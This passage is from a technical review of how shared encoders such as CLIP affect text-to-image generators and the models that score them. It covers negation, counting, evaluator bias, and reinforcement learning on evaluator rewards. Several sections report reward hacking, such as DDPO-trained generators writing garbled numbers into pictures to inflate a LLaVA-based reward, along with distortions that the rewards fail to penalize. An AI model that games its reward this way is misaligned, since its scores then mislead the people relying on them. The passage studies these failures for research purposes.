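The encoder therefore causes some of the failures on negation. But replacing it removed only about a fifth of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the share of failed pictures fell from 70.5% to 55.1%, and about a sixth in SDXL. SDXL's general score also fell. Park and colleagues suggest that this was because both of its text encoders were replaced at once, which may have left the new vectors slightly misaligned with those the generator was trained on.

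With only 107 prompts, chance could account for some of the difference. Cautiously treating the five pictures for each prompt as one observation puts the gain at about 2.4 standard errors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.7 in SDXL, so the SDXL result is less certain.

Because a model did the scoring, its mistakes also matter. Suppose mPLUG accepts a share s of correct pictures and a share m of wrong ones, and that a share p of the pictures is really correct. The measured score is then sp + m(1 − p), and the measured difference between two encoders is

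$$(s-m)(p_2-p_1)$$

Since s − m cannot exceed 1, a judge whose error rates are the same for both encoders can only understate the size of the difference. A judge could create a false difference only if its error rates depended on which encoder the generator used, for example because one encoder led to less recognizable pictures.

CoN-CLIP, an earlier version of CLIP fine-tuned for negation, made the generator worse. It was also slightly worse than ordinary CLIP at matching captions to pictures, which matters for shared blind spots because CLIPScore performs the same task. On VALSE, where the model chooses between a statement and its denial, the ViT-L/14 versions of CoN-CLIP, CLIP and NegationCLIP scored 65.7%, 66.9% and 79.6%. Their negation scores in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are in the same order. Replacing CLIP's text-encoder weights with NegationCLIP's improved both matching and image generation,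 but three encoders are too few to establish how closely the two skills are linked.

It is less clear which part of the retraining helped. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the same photographs with their original captions. For ViT-L/14, this alone raised the VALSE score to 74.9%, well over half the full gain, although it lowered the score of the smaller ViT-B/32. They did not try this encoder in a generator. The improvement in the pictures came from the encoder either way, but some of it may be due to cleaner captions rather than captions with negation.

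In another test, which used ten prompts of the form "a realistic photo of a scene without [object]", NegationCLIP raised Stable Diffusion's success rate from 20% to 94%. A method that uses a language model to delete the unwanted object from the prompt reached 100%, so the drawing network can leave the object out when the prompt doesn't mention it. Some prompts, including "a city without buildings", still failed with the new encoder. Park and colleagues suspect that the drawing network saw few such scenes in its own training, which a better text encoder would not fix.

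### Leaving out too much

*TNG-CLIP* repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 2,000 prompts. Its encoder learned from negated captions, which were generated during training by taking a noun from the caption of a similar photograph and stating that the object was absent. GPT-4o checked separately whether each picture contained what the prompt asked for and whether it left out what the prompt excluded. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed each check.

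| Text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Wanted content present | Excluded object absent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.9 | 42.0 | 32.6 |
| CoN-CLIP | 46.3 | 72.5 | 28.4 |
| TNG-CLIP | 75.8 | 63.1 | 45.7 |
| Smaller CLIP, converted | 45.7 | 67.3 | 28.3 |
| Smaller TNG-CLIP, converted | 63.7 | 68.5 | 41.7 |

The 13-point gain is close to the 15 points Park and colleagues found with a different encoder, judge and set of prompts. With 2,000 prompts, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

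The separate checks also show that CoN-CLIP did badly because it lost the wanted content in more than half of the pictures, even though it left out the excluded object more often than any other encoder in the table.

The last two rows come from a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, whose vectors have the wrong length for Stable Diffusion. A small trained network converts them into imitations of the ViT-L/14 vectors. Ordinary CLIP had no training on negation, yet after conversion the generator left out the excluded object 67.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% before, because it drew less of everything the prompt mentioned. An encoder can therefore appear to handle "without" better when it has only become worse at conveying nouns. This doesn't explain TNG-CLIP's own result, because it lost 5 points on wanted content and gained 21 on exclusion.

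By contrast, SDXL with its original encoders drew the wanted content in 87.1% of pictures but left out the excluded object in only 32.3%. Its combined score of 27.5% was lower than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5's, so drawing the named objects more reliably can make results on negation worse.

### Editing the encoder's output

A more precise experiment changes the vectors directly and controls the size of the change. Hong, Choi and colleagues did this while developing TIE, a method for correcting CLIP's token vectors without retraining. They studied prompts such as "a brown boat and a blue cat", for which generators often omit an object or its color. The second object and its color are missing or wrong more often than the first object and its color.

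CLIP's token vectors all lean toward one common direction, and Hong, Choi and colleagues suspected that words leaning further toward it were more likely to be lost. They rotated the vectors for the objects and attributes by a fixed amount. Rotating them toward the common direction raised the share of lost concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Rotations of the same size in random directions made almost no difference, so the losses depend on where a vector points and not merely on whether it was disturbed.

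Hiding a color word in the first attention layer of the CLIP encoder raised the share of lost concepts by 58.5 percentage points, while hiding it in a middle layer raised the share by only 1.0. Hiding words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer changed the encoder's output 8.4 times as much as hiding the color did, but raised the share of lost concepts by only 1.5 points. CLIP seems to attach colors to objects very early, and the generator cannot compensate when this step fails.

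The full TIE method strengthens the vectors of words at risk and moves each attribute closer to its own object and farther from other objects. In SDXL, it raised the color score from 0.594 to 0.700 and the texture score from 0.596 to 0.670, as judged by a question-answering model based on BLIP. The score for spatial relations hardly changed, from 0.625 to 0.632. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the color score rose only from 0.777 to 0.783. This may be because Stable Diffusion 3 models also encode the prompt with T5, which TIE does not correct, but the newer model also had less room to improve.

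The main experiments did not cover counts or negation. The small change in spatial relations suggests that adjusting existing vectors helps with some skills much more than others. If a vector barely records which object is on the left, strengthening the vector will not add that information.

### A generator trained on an encoder that counts

For counting, the best evidence is an experiment from 2023. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP with an additional loss that it could only reduce by paying attention to numbers. For a picture of three dogs, the training program wrote a false caption with a different number, such as "six dogs". If v is the picture's vector, c the true caption's and c′ the false one's, the loss for that picture is

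$$L_{\text{count}} = -\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot c)}{\exp(v\cdot c)+\exp(v\cdot c')}$$

The two captions differ by one word, and their nouns do not distinguish them. An object detector had already checked that each picture contained the stated number of objects.

The fine-tuned CLIP-B/32 chose the right number from nine options for 75.9% of the pictures in CountBench, compared with 31.7% for the original. More training on ordinary web captions raised accuracy to only 32.9%, and adding the counting pictures without the special loss raised it to 44.3%. The original's poor counting was therefore not a fixed limit of CLIP's design.

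To test whether this carried over to image generation, the researchers trained two versions of Imagen, Google's image generator. One encoded prompts with the original CLIP-L/14 and the other with a counting version. Each generated 12 images per prompt, and the table shows the percentage of images with the requested number of objects. DrawBench is a collection of difficult prompts, and the other prompts were short phrases such as "seven dogs".

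| Prompts | Original CLIP | Counting CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, counting | 24.1 | 40.4 |
| Short phrases, two to six | 34.3 | 68.8 |
| Short phrases, two to ten | 20.0 | 50.2 |

The paper describes this as an improvement of 1.5 to 2 times, though the last row shows a 2.5-fold improvement. The short phrases used every number equally often, so the results for seven to ten can be worked out from the last two rows. On these numbers, the original version was right about 2% of the time and the counting version still only about 27%.

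Some of this gain may have come from the training data rather than the encoder. The description of the experiment mentions only the encoders as a difference between the two generators, but according to the paper's introduction, the improved generator also incorporated the counting training set. If its drawing network trained on those pictures and the baseline's did not, it had more accurately captioned examples of six or seven objects to learn from. The researchers tested the effects of data and loss separately for the encoder but not for the generator.

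### Replacing CLIP with a language model

Other experiments replace CLIP with a different kind of encoder. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced Imagen, trained two generators with one billion parameters each, one using CLIP as its text encoder and the other using T5-XXL. In all 11 DrawBench categories, including counting, human raters preferred the T5 version for how well its images matched the prompts.

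T5-XXL is also much larger, with 4.7 billion parameters compared with 354 million for the text half of CLIP ViT-H/14, so its size could explain the preference. Size alone is less likely to explain it for spatial relations. When Kamath, Hessel and Chang tried to recover captions from CLIP's pooled vector, moving from ViT-B/32 to the larger ViT-L/14 raised accuracy by 20.7 points on prompts without spatial relations but by only 4 points on prompts with them.

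*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used a stricter design, training the same network on the same 46 million pictures each time and changing only the text encoder. In its sample pictures, generators that used the language models Mistral-7B and bge-Gemma2 handled negation better than those that used CLIP or T5-XXL. These are selected examples without success rates, but they suggest that replacing CLIP is not enough to fix negation, since T5 shares no weights with CLIP and had similar trouble.

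### Changing the evaluator's encoder as well

All of these experiments changed the generator but kept the same evaluator. Researchers have to change both to find out whether sharing an encoder affects how an evaluator scores a generator.

*Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Park, Azadi and colleagues, 2021) criticized R-Precision, a common score that measures how often a retrieval model, given a generated picture, picks the right caption out of 100. The retrieval model was usually DAMSM, which many generators had trained against directly. The paper replaced DAMSM with CLIP, which none of the generators it tested had used in training.

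Their results fit the suspicion. On familiar color prompts for birds, DM-GAN's score fell from 64.6 to 53.5 and ControlGAN's from 56.4 to 39.5 when CLIP replaced DAMSM in the evaluator. Both models had trained with DAMSM. The score of DF-GAN, which the paper does not list among the models trained with DAMSM, fell only from 32.8 to 29.1. CLIP's scores also agreed better with human judgments. Soon afterwards, generators began to use CLIP too, so it was no longer an independent way to evaluate them.

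Rambhatla and Misra then found a similar problem with CLIP. They compared two diffusion models, one using CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, and each scored higher than the other when evaluated with its own encoder. This happened on all three sets of prompts, drawn from DrawBench, Winoground and COCO. If one generator were simply better, or one evaluator gave higher scores to both, the ranking would have stayed the same.

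They hypothesize that a picture retains some residual information from the encoder that guided it, and that this information raises the picture's score when the same encoder evaluates it. They did not test this. The score could also be higher without any such information. If a CLIP model's vector for "a bat" leans toward the animal, for example, a generator guided by this vector will tend to draw the animal, and the same model will tend to score that picture highly.

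*On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (2023) asks whether images generated from CLIP vectors get better CLIP scores because the same model is used for both generation and scoring. It answers that CLIP only supplies prompts during generation and only measures the match during scoring. This does not remove the problem, because weights that encode a prompt incorrectly during generation will also do so during scoring.

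Rambhatla and Misra report a second reversal with MID, another score that uses CLIP's vectors. This evidence is weaker because their table marks lower values as better, while their text ranks the higher value first. If the text is right, the generator that uses ViT-L/14 again scored better when MID was computed with ViT-L/14, and the generator that uses OpenCLIP scored better when it was computed with the smaller ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 both come from OpenAI, so this would suggest that the advantage depends on having the same weights rather than on belonging to the same family. If the table is right, the generator that uses ViT-L/14 scored worse when MID was computed with ViT-L/14.

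Even the clearer reversal shows only that an evaluator gives higher scores to a generator with a matching encoder, not that the two share errors about counts. Rambhatla and Misra did not break these scores down by skill, and the reversal also appeared on COCO captions, few of which depend on an exact number. An evaluator could slightly raise the score of every picture from the matching generator, right or wrong, without being any more likely to accept a picture of six apples when the prompt asks for five. The comparison also had no human ratings to show which generator should have scored higher. No direct replication appears to have been published since, although the experiment needs only two generators and two evaluators.

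The same paper has results more relevant to counting. People compared pictures from generators that use CLIP with those from generators that use T5. Among models that generate pixels directly, people preferred the T5 version on counting prompts by 69 votes to 41, but CLIPScore was higher for the CLIP version, at 0.81 to 0.76. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern. But among models that generate images in a compressed space, people preferred the T5 version by 140 votes to 11, and CLIPScore was also higher for T5.

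Across five skills and both types of model, CLIPScore disagreed with people in two of ten comparisons, both times favoring the generator that uses CLIP. This is weak evidence of bias, because people preferred the T5 version in nine of the ten, and almost any error would therefore have favored the CLIP version. The generators in each pair also differed in size and, for the compressed type, in training data.

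Another result is evidence against the idea that CLIP-based generators and evaluators simply share a counting error. Rambhatla and Misra found that CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the caption with the right number from four options 67.8% of the time. With their SelfEval method, the two generators that use CLIP scored 22.8% and 24.4% on counting, slightly below chance, and the two that use T5 scored 25.2% and 26.3%. SelfEval may be too insensitive to detect a generator's counting ability, but if its scores are accurate, CLIP can recognize many counts that the generators cannot handle, whichever encoder they use.

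## What optimization does with an evaluator's errors

CLIP seems to recognize many object counts that generators fail to draw, so a generator trained on CLIP's scores might learn to count better. But the training also leads the generator to produce more of any kind of picture that CLIP overrates. Researchers have observed both effects. Which effect is larger depends largely on how often the evaluator ranks the generator's correct pictures above its incorrect ones.

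### How a reward changes a generator

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several pictures for a prompt and the evaluator scores them. The training program then adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. It compares each picture only with the others made for the same prompt. For a group of G pictures with scores R₁ to R_G, the advantage of picture j is

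$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far a single step can move the generator, and usually penalizes divergence from the original model.

Suppose a generator makes four pictures for "five apples" and CLIP gives them these invented scores, which have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.0187.

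| Picture | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four apples, dim light | 0.30 | −1.07 |
| Five apples, dim light | 0.31 | −0.53 |
| Five apples, good light | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Six apples, best light | 0.35 | +1.60 |

Training on this group makes six well-lit apples more likely and one of the two correct pictures less likely. If the gaps between the scores were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. An evaluator that barely distinguishes the pictures therefore produces a full-strength training signal, even if the small differences in score come only from lighting.

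The smallest possible group shows how accurate an evaluator has to be. With one right and one wrong picture, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the scores. If the evaluator scores the right picture higher with probability p, the right picture's expected advantage is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-1) = 2p - 1$$

If the evaluator prefers the right picture in 50% of pairs, training favors neither right nor wrong pictures. At 60%, training modestly favors right pictures, and below 50% it favors wrong ones. An evaluator can therefore be unreliable on individual pictures and still improve the generator, provided it is right more often than wrong on the pairs this generator makes.

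Best-of-K selection uses the same scores but leaves the generator unchanged. Every prompt gets fresh draws from the same distribution, so the expected overstatement of quality has a limit that grows slowly with K. Training has no such fixed limit, because each round changes what the generator draws in the next. For example, if one kind of picture makes up 1% of the generator's output and always gets the highest score, best-of-four selection delivers it 3.9% of the time. If the developer repeatedly trains the generator to reproduce its best-of-four winners, that picture's share of the output rises to 3.9% after one round, 14.9% after two, 47.4% after three and 92.4% after four. Real training takes smaller steps, but the gains compound in the same way.

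Selection can still do worse than random choice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared several ways of choosing one of 12 Qwen-Image pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, using an object detector to decide which pictures were right. A random choice was right 76.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 95.6%. CLIP did 3.0 points better than random choice, about a sixth of the possible gain. A small reward model trained on altered captions did 6.5 points worse.

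### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black, Janner and colleagues introduced DDPO, an early method for training generators on a reward, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. For one of their rewards, an early VLM called LLaVA described the picture, and a text-similarity measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt.

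This worked well on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The untrained generator never drew that scene correctly, so that prompt alone would have given it no correct pictures to learn from. It improved by learning from prompts with other animals and activities. On prompts of the form "n animals", however, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. One picture has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing influenced LLaVA's judgment of the number of animals, and the reward rose. Black and colleagues give examples of this but don't report how often it happened.

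Training exploited an error that only the evaluator made, since the generator never had to read a number in a picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with the text half of CLIP-L, which stayed frozen during training. The original LLaVA encodes pictures with the image half of CLIP-L, although the DDPO paper does not specify LLaVA's encoder. The two models were therefore probably related, but they had no component in common. The generator's own weakness at counting may have made it easier to get a high score by drawing bad lettering than by drawing the right number of turtles. The experiment cannot show whether a shared weakness at counting also played a part.

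The same reward had a milder side effect, making nearly all the pictures of animals doing human activities more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes are usually cartoons in the generator's training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily. They also took their examples from the last version of each model before its pictures visibly deteriorated, which they chose by hand. Published samples can therefore make a reward look safer than it would be in longer training.

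Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, report that some current reward models still encourage garbled text that the prompt did not request. They also saw generators drift toward photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. Under LLaVA the drift went the other way, so its direction probably depends on the reward and the prompts.

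### Four rewards and the same flaw

Hong, Kao and colleagues compared the effects of four rewards by using each to train the same generator, Janus-Pro, in sizes of one and seven billion parameters. Janus-Pro is a unified model whose own language model reads the prompt. The rewards were HPS, the version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, though the HPS run began to collapse after about 1,200.

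Training mostly improved the scores that measured the same thing as the reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but clearly lowered the scores for correct composition and agreement with the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that model's score, while preference and aesthetic scores fell. The combined reward gave smaller, steadier gains.

Scores from related encoders did not always rise together. PickScore and HPS both descend from CLIP, yet PickScore did not rise consistently during training on HPS. Scores from Grounding DINO, a detector, and ORM, a VLM, did rise together when the larger Janus-Pro was trained on Grounding DINO. Hong, Kao and colleagues attribute this to object recognition being central to both scores. In these runs, what an evaluator measured was a better predictor of its behavior than its encoder was. The aesthetic score is a partial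 exception. It uses CLIP features and rose with HPS, but it also measures something similar to what HPS measures.

Training on HPS gave the pictures vivid, oversaturated colors, and training on the detector or the VLM led to simple scenes with the objects in the center. Under every reward, the pictures also contained distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merging into a bear's head.

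It is less certain that training made such distortions more common. Hong, Kao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. The table gives GPT-4o's scores, from 0 to 1, for consistency with the prompt and for realism.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
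| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

All four rewards made the smaller model's pictures more realistic by this measure. HPS training lowered both of the larger model's scores, which had started much higher. One explanation is that a weak generator can gain a lot from a flawed reward before the flaws begin to matter. GPT-4o could also have missed distortions, so the benchmark is not conclusive. It is safer to conclude that none of the rewards removed the distortions.

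A separate test shows why. Hong, Kao and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one distorted for the same prompt, and recorded which one each evaluator scored higher. A tie counts as half right toward accuracy.

| Evaluator | Type | Clean higher | Tie | Distorted higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Fine-tuned CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | Network on CLIP features | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
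| ImageReward | Fine-tuned BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA | Image-quality network | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | VLM | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | Fine-tuned VLM | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

Evaluators built in very different ways missed the same flaw, so a shared encoder cannot fully explain the failure. None of them specifically checked whether objects had plausible shapes. A tennis racket detector, for example, may score a bent racket as highly as a straight one.

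The evaluators failed in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of the pairs, and usually favored the clean picture in the rest. HPS and DeQA performed close to chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA favored the distorted picture more often than chance would easily explain. Random guessing on 202 pairs would favor the distorted picture in 43% to 57% of them about 95% of the time. The two pictures in a pair can also differ in color and composition, so these two evaluators may have rewarded something other than the distortion.

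The formula for groups of two turns these results into predictions. The expected advantage of the clean picture is the number of pairs in which it scored higher, minus the number in which it scored lower, divided by 202. This is about +0.07 for HPS, −0.17 for Aesthetic Score and +0.16 for Grounding DINO. Training on Grounding DINO should therefore have slightly reduced distortions, but scores from an evaluator designed to detect them did not meaningfully improve in any of the runs. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore does not fully predict the effect of training. The pairs may not have been typical of what the generator drew during training, or the detector may have rewarded conspicuous objects, and distortions such as duplicates came with them.

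### When the score and the quality part

Training on plain CLIP scores produces a similar split. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on CLIP alone and tracked three other evaluators: ICT, which measures agreement with the prompt, and HPS and HP, which predict human preferences. Their method calculates how each small change to a picture would affect the score and adjusts the generator accordingly, rather than ranking groups of pictures. The table shows the change from the original model.

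| Evaluator | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The first 200 steps raised the CLIP score with almost no losses. Most of the losses came later, so the conclusion depends on which point in training is evaluated. In a separate comparison on other prompts, which used the best version from each run, the generator trained on CLIP scored about 2% higher on HPS than the original.

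Stable Diffusion 3 models encode prompts partly with CLIP, so this is one of the few runs in which the generator and the reward are at least closely related. It is also evidence that an evaluator can detect a related evaluator's errors, because HPS is derived from CLIP and its score fell while CLIP's rose. The reverse happened when Ba and colleagues trained the generator on HPS. Its pictures then beat the original model's on 88.3% of prompts by HPS score but on only 37.1% by CLIP score.

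In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used disagreement between evaluators to test for reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and scored it with another. If the first score climbs while the second falls or barely rises, the generator is probably exploiting the first. Two of their pairings used PickScore and HPSv2, with each serving once as the reward and once as the check. Both descend from CLIP, so an error they share would raise both scores and look like an improvement. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, and the test is more convincing when the two evaluators have less in common.

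Zhang and colleagues' own training method can share an encoder in another place. A second network estimates rewards for unfinished pictures, using features from the reward model's encoder. They present this as an advantage because it saves memory and keeps the two networks consistent. The method reduced reward hacking by their test, but a network that receives only the reward model's features is unlikely to detect something those features leave out.

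Generators can exploit unrelated evaluators too. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, which reads prompts through a Mistral VLM, on PickScore and, in a separate run, on their own reward model. They had built that model on Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on about five million human votes. In both runs the reward kept rising while actual quality soon leveled off and then fell. Their model's newer backbone and very large set of human votes did not prevent this. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) likewise found that training on PickScore tends to sacrifice image quality.

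### Learning to count from CLIP

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* provides the best evidence that a generator can learn a skill from an evaluator that is weak at it. Its method, Mask-GRPO, applies GRPO to Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator that fills in a picture piece by piece, with CLIP as the reward. The table shows GenEval accuracy before and after training. GenEval checks the pictures with an object detector, and none of the training prompts were in its style.

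| GenEval category | Show-o | After training on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 52% | 90% |
| Counting | 49% | 69% |
| Position | 11% | 35% |
| Colors on the right objects | 28% | 59% |
| Overall | 53% | 73% |

A detector did the counting, so the improvement was not just a higher CLIP score. The pictures also became slightly more like real photographs, as measured by FID, which fell from 9.24 to 8.32 (lower is better). Reward hacking would not normally produce these results.

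The gain in position is more surprising, because CLIP does little better than guessing on spatial relations. Part of the gain probably comes from drawing both objects more often. Before training, 11% of pictures had the right positions and 52% of the pictures for two-object prompts had both objects, a ratio of about 21%. If that ratio had stayed the same, a success rate of 90% on two objects would have raised position to about 19%. Position actually rose to 35%, which suggests that the generator also learned something about placement, although the two categories use different prompts and the calculation is rough.

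The paper argues that CLIP only has to identify which pictures in a group are closer to the right count, not whether any count is right. This follows from the advantage formula, and the counting result supports it. To check it directly, the researchers took ten correct pictures, such as one of six clocks, and compared CLIP's score for the true caption with its scores for captions giving half and twice the number. The true caption scored highest every time. Averaging the ten individual results gives 36.2 for the true caption, 31.0 for half the number and 31.7 for twice the number. The smallest lead was 0.6, for four handbags.

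This check tests a different comparison from the one GRPO makes. It holds the picture constant and changes the caption, while GRPO holds the prompt constant and compares pictures. As in the fixed-image tests, split the score of picture x for prompt c into the picture's average score a(x) and a part t(x,c) that depends on the prompt. For a right picture x₊ and a wrong one x₋, the difference is

$$r(x_+,c) - r(x_-,c) = [a(x_+) - a(x_-)] + [t(x_+,c) - t(x_-,c)]$$

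The first bracketed term is zero when CLIP scores one picture against two captions. In training it remains, and it includes everything that raises the CLIP score regardless of the prompt. If right and wrong pictures score equally well on this term on average, it only adds noise, which mostly averages out over thousands of groups. If wrong pictures tend to score higher, as a fuller bowl of apples might, the term consistently pushes the generator toward the wrong count.

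The check was also easy, because halving or doubling a number is a larger change than going from five to six, and nine of the ten pictures showed only two or four objects. None of the pictures contained a counting error, so the check did not test whether CLIP would give a lower score to a picture with one.

Another result from the same paper suggests that ranking alone is not enough. The training program discarded groups in which CLIP's scores were unusually close together and generated new ones. Without this filter, the overall GenEval score rose from 53% to only 60%, instead of 73%, so most of the improvement depended on it. The researchers suggest that CLIP cannot distinguish the good pictures from the bad ones in such groups, which fits the way the advantage formula magnifies small differences. The filter cannot detect groups in which CLIP scores bad pictures well above good ones, because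 those scores are far apart.

The researchers also removed the penalty for diverging from the original model, which is one of the usual protections against reward hacking. This version gave the best result, while the version with the penalty scored 62%. However, it needed a low learning rate, and training collapsed at a higher one.

Show-o processes prompts with its own transformer rather than CLIP's text encoder, so Mask-GRPO does not test the case where a generator and its reward share a blind spot. A reward from a different encoder can correct a generator wherever the generator is weaker than the reward.

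### Gender errors in captions

Reinforcement learning can also pass an evaluator's bias to an image-captioning model. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) collected 92,049 photographs of men and women in various occupations, doing activities or with objects. They used CLIPScore to choose between a caption with the right gender and one with the wrong gender for each photograph. It was significantly more accurate for one gender than the other on 54.9% of these occupations, activities and objects, such as "washing" for women and "praying" for men.

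They then trained FIBER, a captioning model, with CLIPScore as the reward. Each training step sampled five captions and weighted them by their scores. Training raised the average CLIPScore from 69.7 to 72.7, but it also raised the share of captions with the wrong gender from 6.3% to 6.8%. The confidence intervals for the two error rates do not overlap. The share of concepts on which FIBER treated men and women differently also rose, from 58.6% to 61.3%.

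A test that Qiu and colleagues ran before training suggests why errors rose. They corrected the gender words in FIBER's captions, and CLIPScore still scored the original caption higher than the corrected one in 53.7% of cases. In a group of two, that would give the corrected caption an expected advantage of about −0.07. This would weakly reinforce the errors, and the rise in errors was correspondingly small. Both captions describe the same photograph, so lighting and style cannot explain the difference in scores.

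The evidence that CLIPScore caused the increase is incomplete. On COCO, gender errors rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Training there on CIDEr, which compares captions with human-written ones, lowered errors to 1.2%. This suggests that the choice of reward matters and that training does not always add gender errors. But Qiu and colleagues could not run the CIDEr comparison on their own photographs, where the increase was clear, because those have no human captions.

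FIBER and CLIPScore were both biased before training, but Qiu and colleagues did not test whether they were biased on the same concepts. If they were, FIBER would already have been producing many of the captions that CLIPScore overrated before training began. The effect of training could then have been larger than with an equally biased but unrelated captioning model, but an experiment with only one captioning model cannot show whether it was.

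### Matched and unmatched encoders

No published experiment appears to have trained the same generator on two comparable rewards, one using the generator's own encoder and one using a different encoder. Among the runs described here, the generator's encoder partly matches the reward's when Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo is trained on CLIP, but not when Show-o is trained on CLIP or FLUX.2-dev on PickScore. These runs cannot replace the missing experiment because they also differ in generator size, training method, training length and how researchers measured the result.

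The closest thing to a matched evaluator is a unified model that rewards itself. In *SRUM* (2025), such a model generates pictures, checks which regions match the prompt and assigns all the rewards for content. For one of the two models it covers, an outside program proposes the regions but does not score them. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) also uses the model's own understanding of pictures to reward generation. This can work when a model recognizes mistakes that it still makes when drawing, as CLIP does with some counts, but it cannot correct mistakes that the model is unable to recognize. Comparing a self-rewarding model with one trained on an outside reward would not isolate the encoder's effect, because the two evaluators would differ in many other ways.

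A direct test would need two generators, A and B, that differ only in their encoders, and two rewards built on the same two encoders. The developer would train each generator on each reward and have people check the pictures. Let q_AB be the improvement in, say, counting when generator A trains on the reward with encoder B, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The average cost of sharing an encoder is then

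$$\frac{(q_{AB} + q_{BA}) - (q_{AA} + q_{BB})}{2}$$

Each generator and each reward appears once on each side of the comparison, so the effect of a faster-learning generator or a better reward cancels out. If shared blind spots matter, the result should be positive, mainly for skills that the encoders handle badly and in different ways. If it were close to zero for counts, spatial relations and negation, the harm in these training runs would have to come mostly from what the rewards measure and the data they were trained on.

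## Measuring how independent an evaluator is

To measure how independent an evaluator is from a generator, researchers have to compare the two models' failures item by item, using labels that come from neither model. Knowing which components the models share is not enough, because an evaluator can repeat a generator's errors without containing its encoder, and two models with the same encoder can fail on different prompts.

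### Failures on the same prompts

Suppose a developer tests a generator and an evaluator on the same 200 prompts. The generator draws one picture for each prompt, and people check it. For each prompt, the evaluator scores two pictures from another source, one right and one wrong, and fails if it does not score the right one higher. It can therefore fail on any prompt, including those the generator gets right. The results in the table are invented.

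| | Evaluator fails | Evaluator succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator fails | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Generator succeeds | 32 | 88 | 120 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Each model fails on 40% of the prompts. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 32 prompts, but both fail on 48. The phi coefficient expresses this excess as a correlation, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same prompts. Let a be the number of prompts on which both fail, b and c the numbers on which only one of them fails, and d the number on which neither does. Then

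$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{48\times 88-32\times 32}{\sqrt{80\times 120\times 80\times 120}} = \frac{3200}{9600} \approx 0.33$$

A related measure, error consistency, comes from research that compared image classifiers with people. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) gave both the same images and counted how often they were both right or both wrong. It then subtracted the agreement expected by chance and divided by the largest possible excess:

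$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

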